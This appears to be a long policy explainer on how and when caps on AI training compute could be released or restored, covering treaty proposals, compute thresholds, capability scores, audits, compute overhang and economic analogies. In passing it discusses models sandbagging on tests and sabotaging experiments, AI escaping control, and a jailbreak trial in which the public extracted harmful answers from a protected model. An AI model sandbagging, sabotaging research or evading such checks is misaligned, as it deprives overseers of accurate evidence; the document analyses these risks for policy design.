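| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
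| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. Finke found little precedent for using it as a release trigger, because none of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed sets exit criteria that void the treaty entirely.

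These ratings are Finke's own judgement, and he gives brief reasons for them. He rates the precedent for having no release condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but gives no numerical weights. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and high, medium and low ratings earned 3, 2 and 1 points, preparedness would score 23 out of 30, the absence of incidents 21 and a fixed time limit 19.

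An automatic trigger needs a different ranking, because nobody is there to interpret an unclear result. If accuracy and verifiability swap weights, preparedness drops to 21, and the time limit and the absence of incidents tie for first at 23, even though the time limit has a low rating for accuracy.

### Prices and dates

The price of renting AI chips is a quick signal, because cloud companies post their rates and anyone can read them the same day. But a high price is poor evidence of safety, as the comparison with coffee showed, and a rental price might not even measure how much the cap constrains developers. A cap on training runs frees chips for other work, so rents could fall even while developers badly wanted permission to train.

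Other buyers also affect the price of compute. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. A memory shortage could therefore raise the price of compute even if AI models' capabilities stayed the same.

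A date is even easier to verify. Its weakness is that developers who are confident the limit will lapse can prepare for that day, and Finke adds that everyone with a stake in renewal knows when to start lobbying.

A release date can also be set separately for each model. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training on 1 March 2027 could start helping to build its successors on 1 December. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days works the same way, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

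The nine-month rule restrains companies more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every nine months, a company must do its research with a model that handles tasks half as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every four months, the permitted model handles tasks only about a fifth as long. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly can accept the rule, since they expect it to be a small burden.

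But the nine months pass regardless of what anyone learns about the model. If auditors caught it sabotaging experiments in month five, this rule alone would still clear it in month nine.

Anthropic avoided that problem when it postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress on security by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The pause could therefore end in January at the earliest, and Anthropic still has to decide whether to resume.

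### Why a compute threshold drifts

Suppose a regulator restricts the deployment of AI models but lifts the restriction for any model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and so predict whether the restriction will apply. California must consider this kind of predictability when it reviews the definitions in its frontier AI law each year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors for that review, which also include how easily developers can determine whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

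However, the same amount of compute produces more capability each year, as developers find better algorithms and data. The table shows how much training compute today would match a 10²⁵ FLOP run two years from now, and how far the threshold would have to fall to keep its original effect.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth after one year | Worth after two years | Threshold with the original effect after two years |
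|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

A fixed compute cap therefore loosens a little every month, even without a scheduled release. With threefold annual gains, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after a year what 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Finke acknowledges that the compute limit in his own imagined agreement wouldn't pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

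A rule could lower the limit on a schedule, but someone would have to choose the rate. If the regulator cut the limit threefold each year and efficiency actually rose sixfold, the limit would be four times too loose after two years. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much higher figure. At that rate, a run using the same compute would be worth 3,600 times as much after two years. One objection in the post's discussion is that the method's results span a very wide range and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much.

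The thresholds in current law may already be out of date. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both the original run and later training such as fine-tuning. If McCandlish counted the same stages, most of a leading developer's 2026 models fall below the threshold. Outsiders would need Anthropic's records to check his claim.

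Regular review is the usual remedy for outdated thresholds. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would start with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for developers with large revenues or research budgets, and would require a review at least once a year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic wants the criteria to shift eventually from compute to capability, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. In California, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, so an outdated threshold can remain in law after a review.

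### Capability scores

A test of what a model can do avoids the drift because it measures what training produced instead of the compute it used. But the developer or an outside tester can run it only once the model exists, when the capability already exists too, so the signal comes later than a compute figure.

One such score is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law restricted models with a horizon above 24 hours, it would be unclear from that estimate whether the restriction applied to Mythos Preview. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly 11 months of progress if horizons doubled every four months.

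METR's difficulty was partly that its tasks were too short for the model. Any test with a fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy for new models, and a trigger would probably matter most at that point.

According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, a measure that isn't limited in this way. A base model has finished pre-training and had no further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can measure this during training, and they don't need to keep finding harder questions. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly after further training, which often adds the skills a safety cap is meant to control. The score also depends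 on the text that testers choose, and it improves if the model has already seen that text.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. To apply such limits, a regulator would need a test that could measure how far an AI exceeds human ability, even when no human could do the tasks or easily mark the answers.

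If a low score would release a company from the cap, the company might also train its model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues think testers could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

A capability score is also more useful for starting a cap than for ending one. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that when automated AI research crosses a set threshold, incentives should move computing power and staff to other uses, such as serving customers and building new applications. Crossing the threshold is a clear reason to tighten restrictions, but the score is unlikely to fall back and show that they can end, because developers don't forget how to build a capable model. A release trigger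 therefore also needs to measure whether safeguards have caught up.

### Compute shares that follow a score

Lifland and colleagues propose using capability scores to adjust a different limit. An AI company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would still earn money from most of its chips, so the limit would cost it less than an outright pause.

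The company would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25% it sets aside for safety. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because many projects do both. With the publishing rule, if the company used its safety share for work on capabilities, its competitors would benefit without contributing to the work. Auditors could allow some secrecy, for instance to protect a model's design. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publishing rules worked.

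Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI systems, because otherwise the 70% could still help train the next model.

The government would measure the most capable models, including those the companies had not released, and change the shares if progress was too fast or needlessly slow. Lifland and colleagues leave these changes to officials, but a release trigger could make some of them automatically. For example, it could lower the customer share from 70% to 65% after any half-year in which the leading score rose by less than a set amount.

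That would double the compute for capabilities from 5% to 10%. At a company with a million chips, 50,000 more would go to building stronger models. The rule is also flawed because a limit that works could slow progress and so trigger its own loosening. The coffee quotas avoided a similar cycle of loosening and tightening by returning at a lower price than the one that suspended them, but here the faster progress would already have produced a better model before the limit tightened again.

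Lifland and colleagues see another weakness in fixed shares, which provide most of the extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. That time would be worth more later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI systems could help with the safety work.

### Checking how companies use their chips

A limit on compute shares works only if someone can check those shares. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

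First, the company logs who ran each job on its chips, the type of chip, how long the job ran, and the code and data it used. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more work per hour. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by purpose. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it did not count as capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

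In one of their examples, a company under no limit spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, so it counts towards capabilities, bringing that share to 66%. Safeguards that screen for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% sits idle. In a second example, where the company slows down, capabilities take 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

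A company could defeat an audit by hiding or misdescribing work, and Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if a company does this. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. They reached this figure by argument, so a trial with a real company could produce a different one.

If the error is six percentage points of all compute, auditors who measured 20% for capabilities would know that the true share was between 14% and 26%. That is precise enough to distinguish a real slowdown from the 66% in the first example, but not for the limit Lifland and colleagues have in mind, which gives capabilities only 5%. A company that appeared to obey that limit could be using up to 11%, more than twice its allowance, and a five-point release would be smaller than the error.

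Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties, such as their financial disclosures. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires. The state may also ask for some of these figures directly. Its expert panel recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also proposed giving the state power to cap AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If California adopted both proposals, it would have a cap and a published number to which it could tie the cap's release.

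### Counting incidents

A count of incidents seems more reliable than a forecast because it records harms that have already happened. Finke thinks the record of models already in use could show whether controls on misuse work. But he treats a period with few or no incidents as only weak evidence for loosening the cap, since models trained without the cap could behave differently from those already in use.

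The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Better policing could reduce the number of malicious incidents without making any model safer, and wider use of AI could raise the total even if each use became less risky.

The count also depends on who has to report. California's panel wants to widen the duty to report and to shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reports would keep the count more up to date. But if a trigger released a cap after any year with fewer than 200 reported incidents, a wider duty might raise the count from 190 to 260 and keep the cap in place, even though nothing had become more dangerous.

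Companies that wanted the cap lifted would have a reason to hide incidents, and Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also predicts that incidents such as break-ins to outside databases will become more frequent as AI improves. A trigger that required a low incident count might then never lift the cap, while one that compared incidents with total use could lift it as use grew.

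An incident count probably works better for delaying a release than for triggering one. A rule could postpone a release that was otherwise due if a serious incident had occurred in the past six months. Reporting delays matter less for that purpose, and a company gains nothing from a period without reported incidents unless it has also met the main condition.

### Asking experts

A council of experts could consider all of this evidence together. Finke discusses asking such a council how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. As he words it, the agreement would end if the probability of catastrophe is substantially lower with the agreement than without it. This must be a slip, because that would be a reason to keep the agreement.

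Even when the comparison is made in the right direction, governments might reject the result. One might worry more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, and another might accept more risk than the council would. If the council's estimate released the cap automatically, a government that disagreed would have no say, and Finke thinks this would make states less willing to sign.

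Experts may also take a long time to agree. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese specialists now, but expects contradictory answers and no clear majority. He thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent. If so, experts might agree only after something has gone badly wrong.

The council could instead judge whether researchers have solved narrower problems from a list, like the lists of unsolved problems in mathematics. One might be to prove that an AI system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Another might be to identify all the concepts a model uses internally and explain its answers from them. Finke acknowledges that many developers treat the first as impractical, and that nobody has turned the second into an agreed test. None of his suggested conditions would remove the danger on its own.

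One trial shows how a test can mislead. Developers invited testers to try to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total and got many harmful answers, but none of them succeeded on all ten questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A release trigger that required only that no tester succeed on every question would have lifted the cap after the first trial.

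### Reviewed safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a single score, it can combine test results with the developer's security, monitoring and emergency plans. If a safety case were the release condition, the developer could go ahead once a reviewer had accepted the argument. The developer makes its case before it trains or deploys the model, so the signal can arrive in time if the review is fast enough.

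InfoCom reports that one of the five rules in Amodei's November outline would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The block could presumably end when the safeguards caught up, but someone would have to decide what level of safeguards matches a given level of capability.

Lifland and colleagues propose a limit on each company's risk, which would turn the judgement into a number. The number would be a weighted average of estimates from several assessors who have the same access as an employee. They consider this the best approach if governments can do it well. A company could gain room under the limit by choosing a safer but more expensive design, or by planning what to do if a training run produced a much more capable model than expected, whereas fixed compute shares wouldn't reward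 it for either.

However, the average can hide large disagreements, and the choice of one assessor can decide the release. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk per month and three assessors, weighted equally, estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.9%, so the company must stop. If a different third assessor estimates 0.8%, the average falls to 0.5% and the company can continue.

It would take a long time to learn from experience which assessor was right. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 89% if the true risk were 1% a month, and 99% if it were 0.1%. For comparison, Lifland and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and decades of flights, but assessors of advanced AI would have to rely much more on argument.

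Reviewers may also be reluctant to disappoint the companies they review. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The state's panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies and that the state should be able to revoke auditors' licences. That would reduce commercial pressure but give the government more influence. Lifland and colleagues warn that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies equally to every leading company.

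A very strict standard can be impossible to meet. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company had to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. No safety case can provide that certainty. A reviewed safety case can set a more realistic standard, but release still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and only what follows their decision is automatic.

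### A deadline for choosing the condition

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation drafts the conditions for loosening the limit, rather than choosing any of these measures himself. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on the draft by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before deciding what to do. Because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was depleted, Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and postpone only the terms of release.

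Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances because an outsider might acquire enough chips to match the signatories and start building a data center. The fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. A little over a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could realistically build advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an awkward precedent for omitting the clause, because Japan used its right to end the treaty with two years' notice.

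The plan avoids committing anyone to a bad measurement now, but its five-year date is still a release trigger. The limit ends on that date unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wanted the limit gone could reject every draft, refuse the extension and wait. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. This would remove the veto of any country outside the group, but the United States and China would both expect to be in it.

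## How do people prepare for a release, and can the cap be restored?

Under Finke's five-year agreement, a developer could spend the fifth year buying chips to use in the sixth. Economists have studied this kind of anticipation in commodity stocks, permit reserves and stock exchanges. They often conclude that preparation can change when or whether a market reaches a threshold.

### A run on a fixed-price stock

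Governments have often tried to hold down a commodity's price by selling it from a stockpile. In *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, Salant (1980) explained why such a stockpile tends to run out in a single day, well before ordinary buyers would have used it up.

Suppose a government holds the world's last 96 units of a metal and offers them at $10 each. Manufacturers buy 10 units a year at that price and one fewer for each dollar the price rises, so they buy none at $20. The interest rate is 10%.

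If manufacturers were the only buyers, the metal would run out in the tenth year and the price would jump to $20. A trader who bought just before the jump would double their money overnight. Every trader can work this out, so they would all try to buy at that moment. The stock would then run out sooner, so they would have to buy even earlier.

Traders move the purchase earlier only until the price no longer jumps when they buy. After the purchase, the price starts at $10 and rises by 10% a year, so holding metal earns the same as lending money. At those prices, manufacturers buy 10 units in the first year after the purchase, 9 in the second and so on down to half a unit in the eighth, about 46 in total. Traders therefore buy the entire stock when it falls to 46 units, at the end of the fifth year. If they bought earlier, they would have more metal than they could sell at those prices, and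 if they waited, someone else would buy it first.

In this example, the government's fixed price lasts about half as long as it would have without the traders, even though nobody makes a mistake or spreads a rumour. The traders earn only ordinary interest, and they save manufacturers from a sudden price jump.

A bigger stockpile doesn't solve the problem. Salant also considers a crop whose average harvest matches demand at the official price. The stock then rises and falls at random, like a gambler's money in a fair game, until a run of bad harvests pushes it below the level at which traders buy all of it. Salant finds that such attacks are almost certain to recur, however large the original stock. Townsend (1977), in *The Eventual Failure of Price Fixing Schemes*, had already proved that a similar scheme fails with probability 1. Neither result establishes how soon this happens, so a large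 stock might last for decades.

In the best-known case, the United States pegged gold at $35 an ounce from 1934, and inflation gradually lowered its real price. Traders rushed to buy gold in 1968, and the government stopped selling to them before its stock ran out. In Salant's model, such a rush comes earlier if traders expect the government to hold back some of its stock.

*There they go again* (2024), a commentary on farm policy, argues that governments often fail in the opposite way. Producers like high prices, so officials avoid selling from the stock when prices rise. An automatic rule would overcome that reluctance, but it would also let traders predict when the sale will come.

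### Setting off a permit reserve

A reserve of pollution permits is also a limited stock sold at a set price, so traders could buy it out in the same way. That shouldn't happen under a price ceiling with unlimited permits, because the regulator can't run out of permits to sell.

Stocking (2012), in *Unintended consequences of price controls*, showed that even with an unlimited supply, companies could profit from buying permits at the ceiling price while the market price was lower. The extra supply would make all their other permits cheaper.

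The working-paper version, *Unintended Consequences of Price Controls* (Stocking, 2010), gives an example in which a government sells 5 billion permits and companies would use 5.1 billion if permits were free. The market price is $20 and the ceiling is $30. Buying all 5 billion permits at the market price would cost $100 billion. If companies first bought 100 million extra permits at the ceiling, for $3 billion, there would be enough for everyone and the price of the rest would fall to zero. Emissions would then be as high as if there were no cap.

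Each company would prefer to let the others pay the $3 billion. An open agreement to share the cost would be illegal, so they would have to cooperate without one. But a big enough company wouldn't need partners. The smallest share of the market that makes a small purchase worthwhile is:

share = (ceiling − price) / price × e / (1 − f)

Here e is the percentage by which total demand for permits falls when the price rises by 1%, and f is the same percentage for the companies making the purchase. Stocking uses 0.12 for e and 0.10 for f. With a price of $20 and a ceiling of $30, the share is 0.5 × 0.133, or about 7% of the market. At a price of $25 with the same ceiling, it is under 3%.

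The trick works less well if companies can save permits for later years. In a scheme that issued 130 billion permits over 40 years, where permits could be used in any year, an extra 400 million would lower the price by only about 2.5%. A minimum price also limits the gain.

Inaccurate information could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a report suggests that emissions will be much harder to cut than companies had thought. The price hits the ceiling, and companies buy 100 million extra permits. A month later someone finds an error in the report. The price collapses, but the extra permits stay in the market because the schemes Stocking considered had no way to take them back.

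The deliberate version works only if the reserve sells to anyone with $30, whatever the market price. A regulator could prevent it by opening the reserve only once the market price reached the trigger, but that wouldn't stop the version with a false report.

A market in permits for AI training would have few buyers, and one developer could easily account for more than 7% of demand. Whether manipulation was profitable would depend on how much demand responded to price. In Stocking's model, it would never be profitable if a 1% price rise reduced demand by 1%. Nobody has estimated this response for training permits because no such market exists.

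### The pull of a trading halt

Stock exchanges offer evidence of how people behave near a known threshold. A circuit breaker halts trading when share prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to calm down. As prices near the threshold, investors who fear being unable to sell may rush to sell first, pushing prices closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45% in three months of 2015. A 5% move in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27 and ended for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the index reached the first threshold at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58. Regulators suspended the rule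 from the next day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains why investors might sell before a trading halt even without panicking. Optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly. As a halt gets closer, they sell shares to reduce their borrowing, and the price comes to reflect the views of the pessimists.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared the four days when China's circuit breaker was in force with an earlier period when the index also moved far enough that the rule would have caused a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold, but only while the rule was in force. Demand for immediate trades increased, but the supply of offers didn't. They found no such change in the market's general direction or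 its ordinary volatility.

Other researchers see a broader effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) published a later version of the 2017 model, in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, and reported that market data supported its predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares and found that, on one measure, the daily ceiling's pull on individual share prices grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

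Four trading days are thin evidence, and Jian and colleagues describe the findings from other markets as mixed. The American circuit breaker halted trading on 27 October 1997, and prices reached the second threshold only 24 minutes after the market reopened. The market steadied the next day. The United States kept its circuit breaker but moved the thresholds much further from normal prices.

Two findings could help anyone designing a trigger. Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often prices reach the threshold afterwards, because the rule changes behaviour. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by choosing a threshold based on how often the trigger variable had crossed it in the past. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trade when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level, which weakens the magnet effect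 in its model.

A circuit breaker imposes a restriction, so it most resembles reinstating an AI cap after a temporary release. Developers who knew the date the cap would return would have a reason to rush their largest training runs before then.

### Compute overhang

While a cap is in force, developers can prepare for its end by ordering chips, securing electricity, collecting data and testing designs in small experiments. Compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up while its use is restricted and that developers can use as soon as the restriction ends.

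*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Suppose one developer's stock of chips grows at that rate, from 100,000 H100s to 1 million, while a cap limits each of its training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, a million H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so the developer could pass the old limit within eight hours after the cap is lifted.

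If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the developer would have 90 times its original effective capacity (10 × 3 × 3). Without a cap, it would probably have trained several models of increasing size over those two years, and testers could have studied each one. After a sudden release, the developer could skip straight to the largest model.

Lifland and colleagues compare unused compute to "dry tinder" and warn that it could lead to extremely fast progress once an international agreement dissolves. They worry less about domestic limits, which would be shorter. In *AI 2040*, their plan for an international agreement, they suggest "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this risk. The name recalls nuclear deterrence, so the idea is presumably that any country that abandoned the agreement would expect to lose its chips.

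Companies can build up more than chips before a release. Lifland and colleagues point out that even if companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, they might have produced training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The size of the overhang depends on how strongly developers believe the release will happen. If a developer thinks a cap is permanent, it will buy only the chips it needs to serve its customers. A reliable trigger makes a cap easier to accept, but it also gives developers a reason to buy more chips, which makes the cap's end more dangerous. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so developers, like Salant's traders, would prefer to buy as late as possible. But a factory can't deliver a million chips in a week, so they would still have to order well ahead.

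A cap on chip production would leave people far fewer chips to stockpile before a release. Barnett and colleagues describe a global halt to the production of new AI chips, which they think rival countries could verify fairly easily because the factories are few, large and fragile. If the halt ended, factories would need time to produce enough chips for a big jump in computing power. However, existing chips would keep running during the halt, and better algorithms would get more out of them.

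Some developers and governments may also prepare before a cap begins. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips so they could keep using them in secret. A temporary release would give them another chance to stockpile.

### What a restored cap leaves behind

When the coffee quotas returned in 1987, they applied to a new season's crop. Exporters had sold a lot of coffee during the suspension, but people drank most of it, and further supply depended on new harvests. A model trained while a compute cap was suspended would still exist after the cap was restored.

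Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP lapses for 60 days and then comes back. A developer with 1 million H100s has a training run ready and starts it on the first day. The run finishes by day 40, having used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 140 times the cap. Customers get access to the model on day 45. The developer then trains a much smaller model on the large one's answers and, on day 55, publishes it for anyone to download and run. During the lapse, its engineers also discover a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds. On day 60, the developer is halfway through a second large run.

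| Effect of the release | After the cap returns | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for large training runs | Ends | Yes |
| Second large run | Stops, but the half-trained model remains | Partly |
| Customers' access to the large model | Continues unless the cap also covers deployment | Possible |
| The large model | Stays on the developer's servers | No |
| The published small model | Stays with everyone who downloaded it | No |
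| The new training method | Engineers still know it | No |
| Chips bought for the release | Stay in the data center | Only if the government removes them |

The restored cap is also weaker than before. With the new method, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁵. Developers can also train small models on the large model's answers without exceeding the limit.

A government could order the developer to delete the large model, but other countries would find it hard to confirm the deletion, because verifying that no copy remains is an unsolved problem. Barnett explains that ordinary training already creates many copies on different chips, and that the largest published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

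Controlling the model's use instead would mean watching far more hardware. According to Barnett, a leading model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A regulator that had been inspecting a few hundred large data centers might have to inspect any room that could hold a small rack of chips.

Barnett rates how reversible various setbacks to AI control would be. Training or publishing a dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse, and so is progress in algorithms. Losing track of existing chips is "difficult" to reverse. Political setbacks, such as countries refusing inspections, can mostly be undone. The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt. But the reasons for the ratings on models are mostly technical, so readers who reject a halt could still accept those ratings.

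Testers can find out whether the large model is harmful only once it exists, and by then restoring the cap can't remove it. If the model turns out to be harmless, none of this matters much, and refusing the release would have delayed useful progress by 60 days for no benefit.

### Comparing release designs

The lasting effects of a release depend largely on its design. The table compares several designs for the same developer, which has 1 million H100s and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

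| Design | Largest run in the first 60 days | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Nothing | The whole overhang becomes usable at once |
| One step that doubles the cap | 2 × 10²⁵ | The size of the jump | Later steps add up |
| Two doublings, 30 days apart | 4 × 10²⁵ | The size and speed of the jump | Some dangers take longer than 30 days to appear |
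| A confirmation window 90 days longer | 2 × 10²⁷, but 90 days later | Releases caused by a brief spike | Developers get more notice |
| Release to named projects only | Set for each project | The number of new models | Someone has to choose the projects |
| Suspension with automatic return on day 61 | 2 × 10²⁷ | The length of the release | Developers rush to finish |

A stepped release does the most to contain an overhang. The cap would have to double eight times before this developer could legally run as much computation as a full suspension would let it run in 60 days. With 30 days between doublings, that would take seven months, and testers could examine a model from each step before the next.

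A million H100s could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours, so almost all of the pause would be for testing. The pause is useful only if bad results can stop the next step. Tests can be wrong, so a regulator would do better to keep each step small enough that one missed warning isn't disastrous.

A longer confirmation window also means a longer public countdown, like the one coffee traders followed in 1986, and AI developers could use the notice to order chips. Keeping the terms secret also has a drawback. In the 1960s the United States had gold that it might sell to lower the price, but it never said when it would. Stocking reports that economists blame this uncertainty for a faster rise in the gold price.

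If the release covers only named projects, other developers have less reason to stockpile chips, because they still can't use the chips for large runs when the cap loosens. However, they have a reason to lobby for a place on the list. The permit would also have to specify where the developer may keep the finished model and who may use it.

Automatic reinstatement avoids the long negotiation that delayed the return of the coffee quotas. But a developer might skip safety tests in the rush to finish before the deadline. A ban on new large runs after day 30 could reduce that rush by leaving the second month for testing. Developers would then hurry to start by day 30, but they wouldn't gain anything by cutting the tests short.

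These designs work better together than separately. If the cap doubled for 60 days and then returned automatically, a mistake would leave behind models trained with twice the old limit instead of 200 times that limit.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

A cap that returns automatically still depends on developers obeying it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chips through "offline licensing", as part of a plan for a global system that could pause AI training.

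In a typical version, the manufacturer adds a secure circuit that can recognise a regulator's digital signature. The regulator issues a signed licence that lets one particular chip perform a set number of operations. The owner loads the licence from a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another.

An H100 can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a licence for that many operations would last at least 30 days. An owner who used the chip less could save some of the allowance, and saved allowances would be another kind of overhang. An expiry date would prevent that, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

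With such chips, the regulator would issue more generous licences for a 60-day release, and these would expire on day 60. If officials then disagreed about what to do next, the chips would return to the old limit by default, without a vote.

A licence that switches a chip off would also cut off customers using existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues list another control that could help, in which chips can connect only in fixed groups. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, but a small group can serve a finished model by itself. The regulator could let the small groups keep running and require a special licence to link them.

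Licensing would not remove models that already exist, and chips made before the scheme began would not need a licence. If the world's computing power then grew tenfold and every new chip needed a licence, the scheme would cover 90% of the total. The other 10% would equal all the computing power in the world when the scheme began.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls built into chips as low in technical readiness, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes. A year later, Barnett wrote that monitoring tools still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by governments. That is much harder than keeping out ordinary hackers, because a country that owns the chips can take them apart at leisure.

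Cost is the most immediate objection. Chip designers would have to add and test the secure circuit, and someone would have to issue the licences. With monthly renewals, a million chips would need more than 33,000 licences a day. Software could issue most of them, but every chip owner would then depend on it for renewals.

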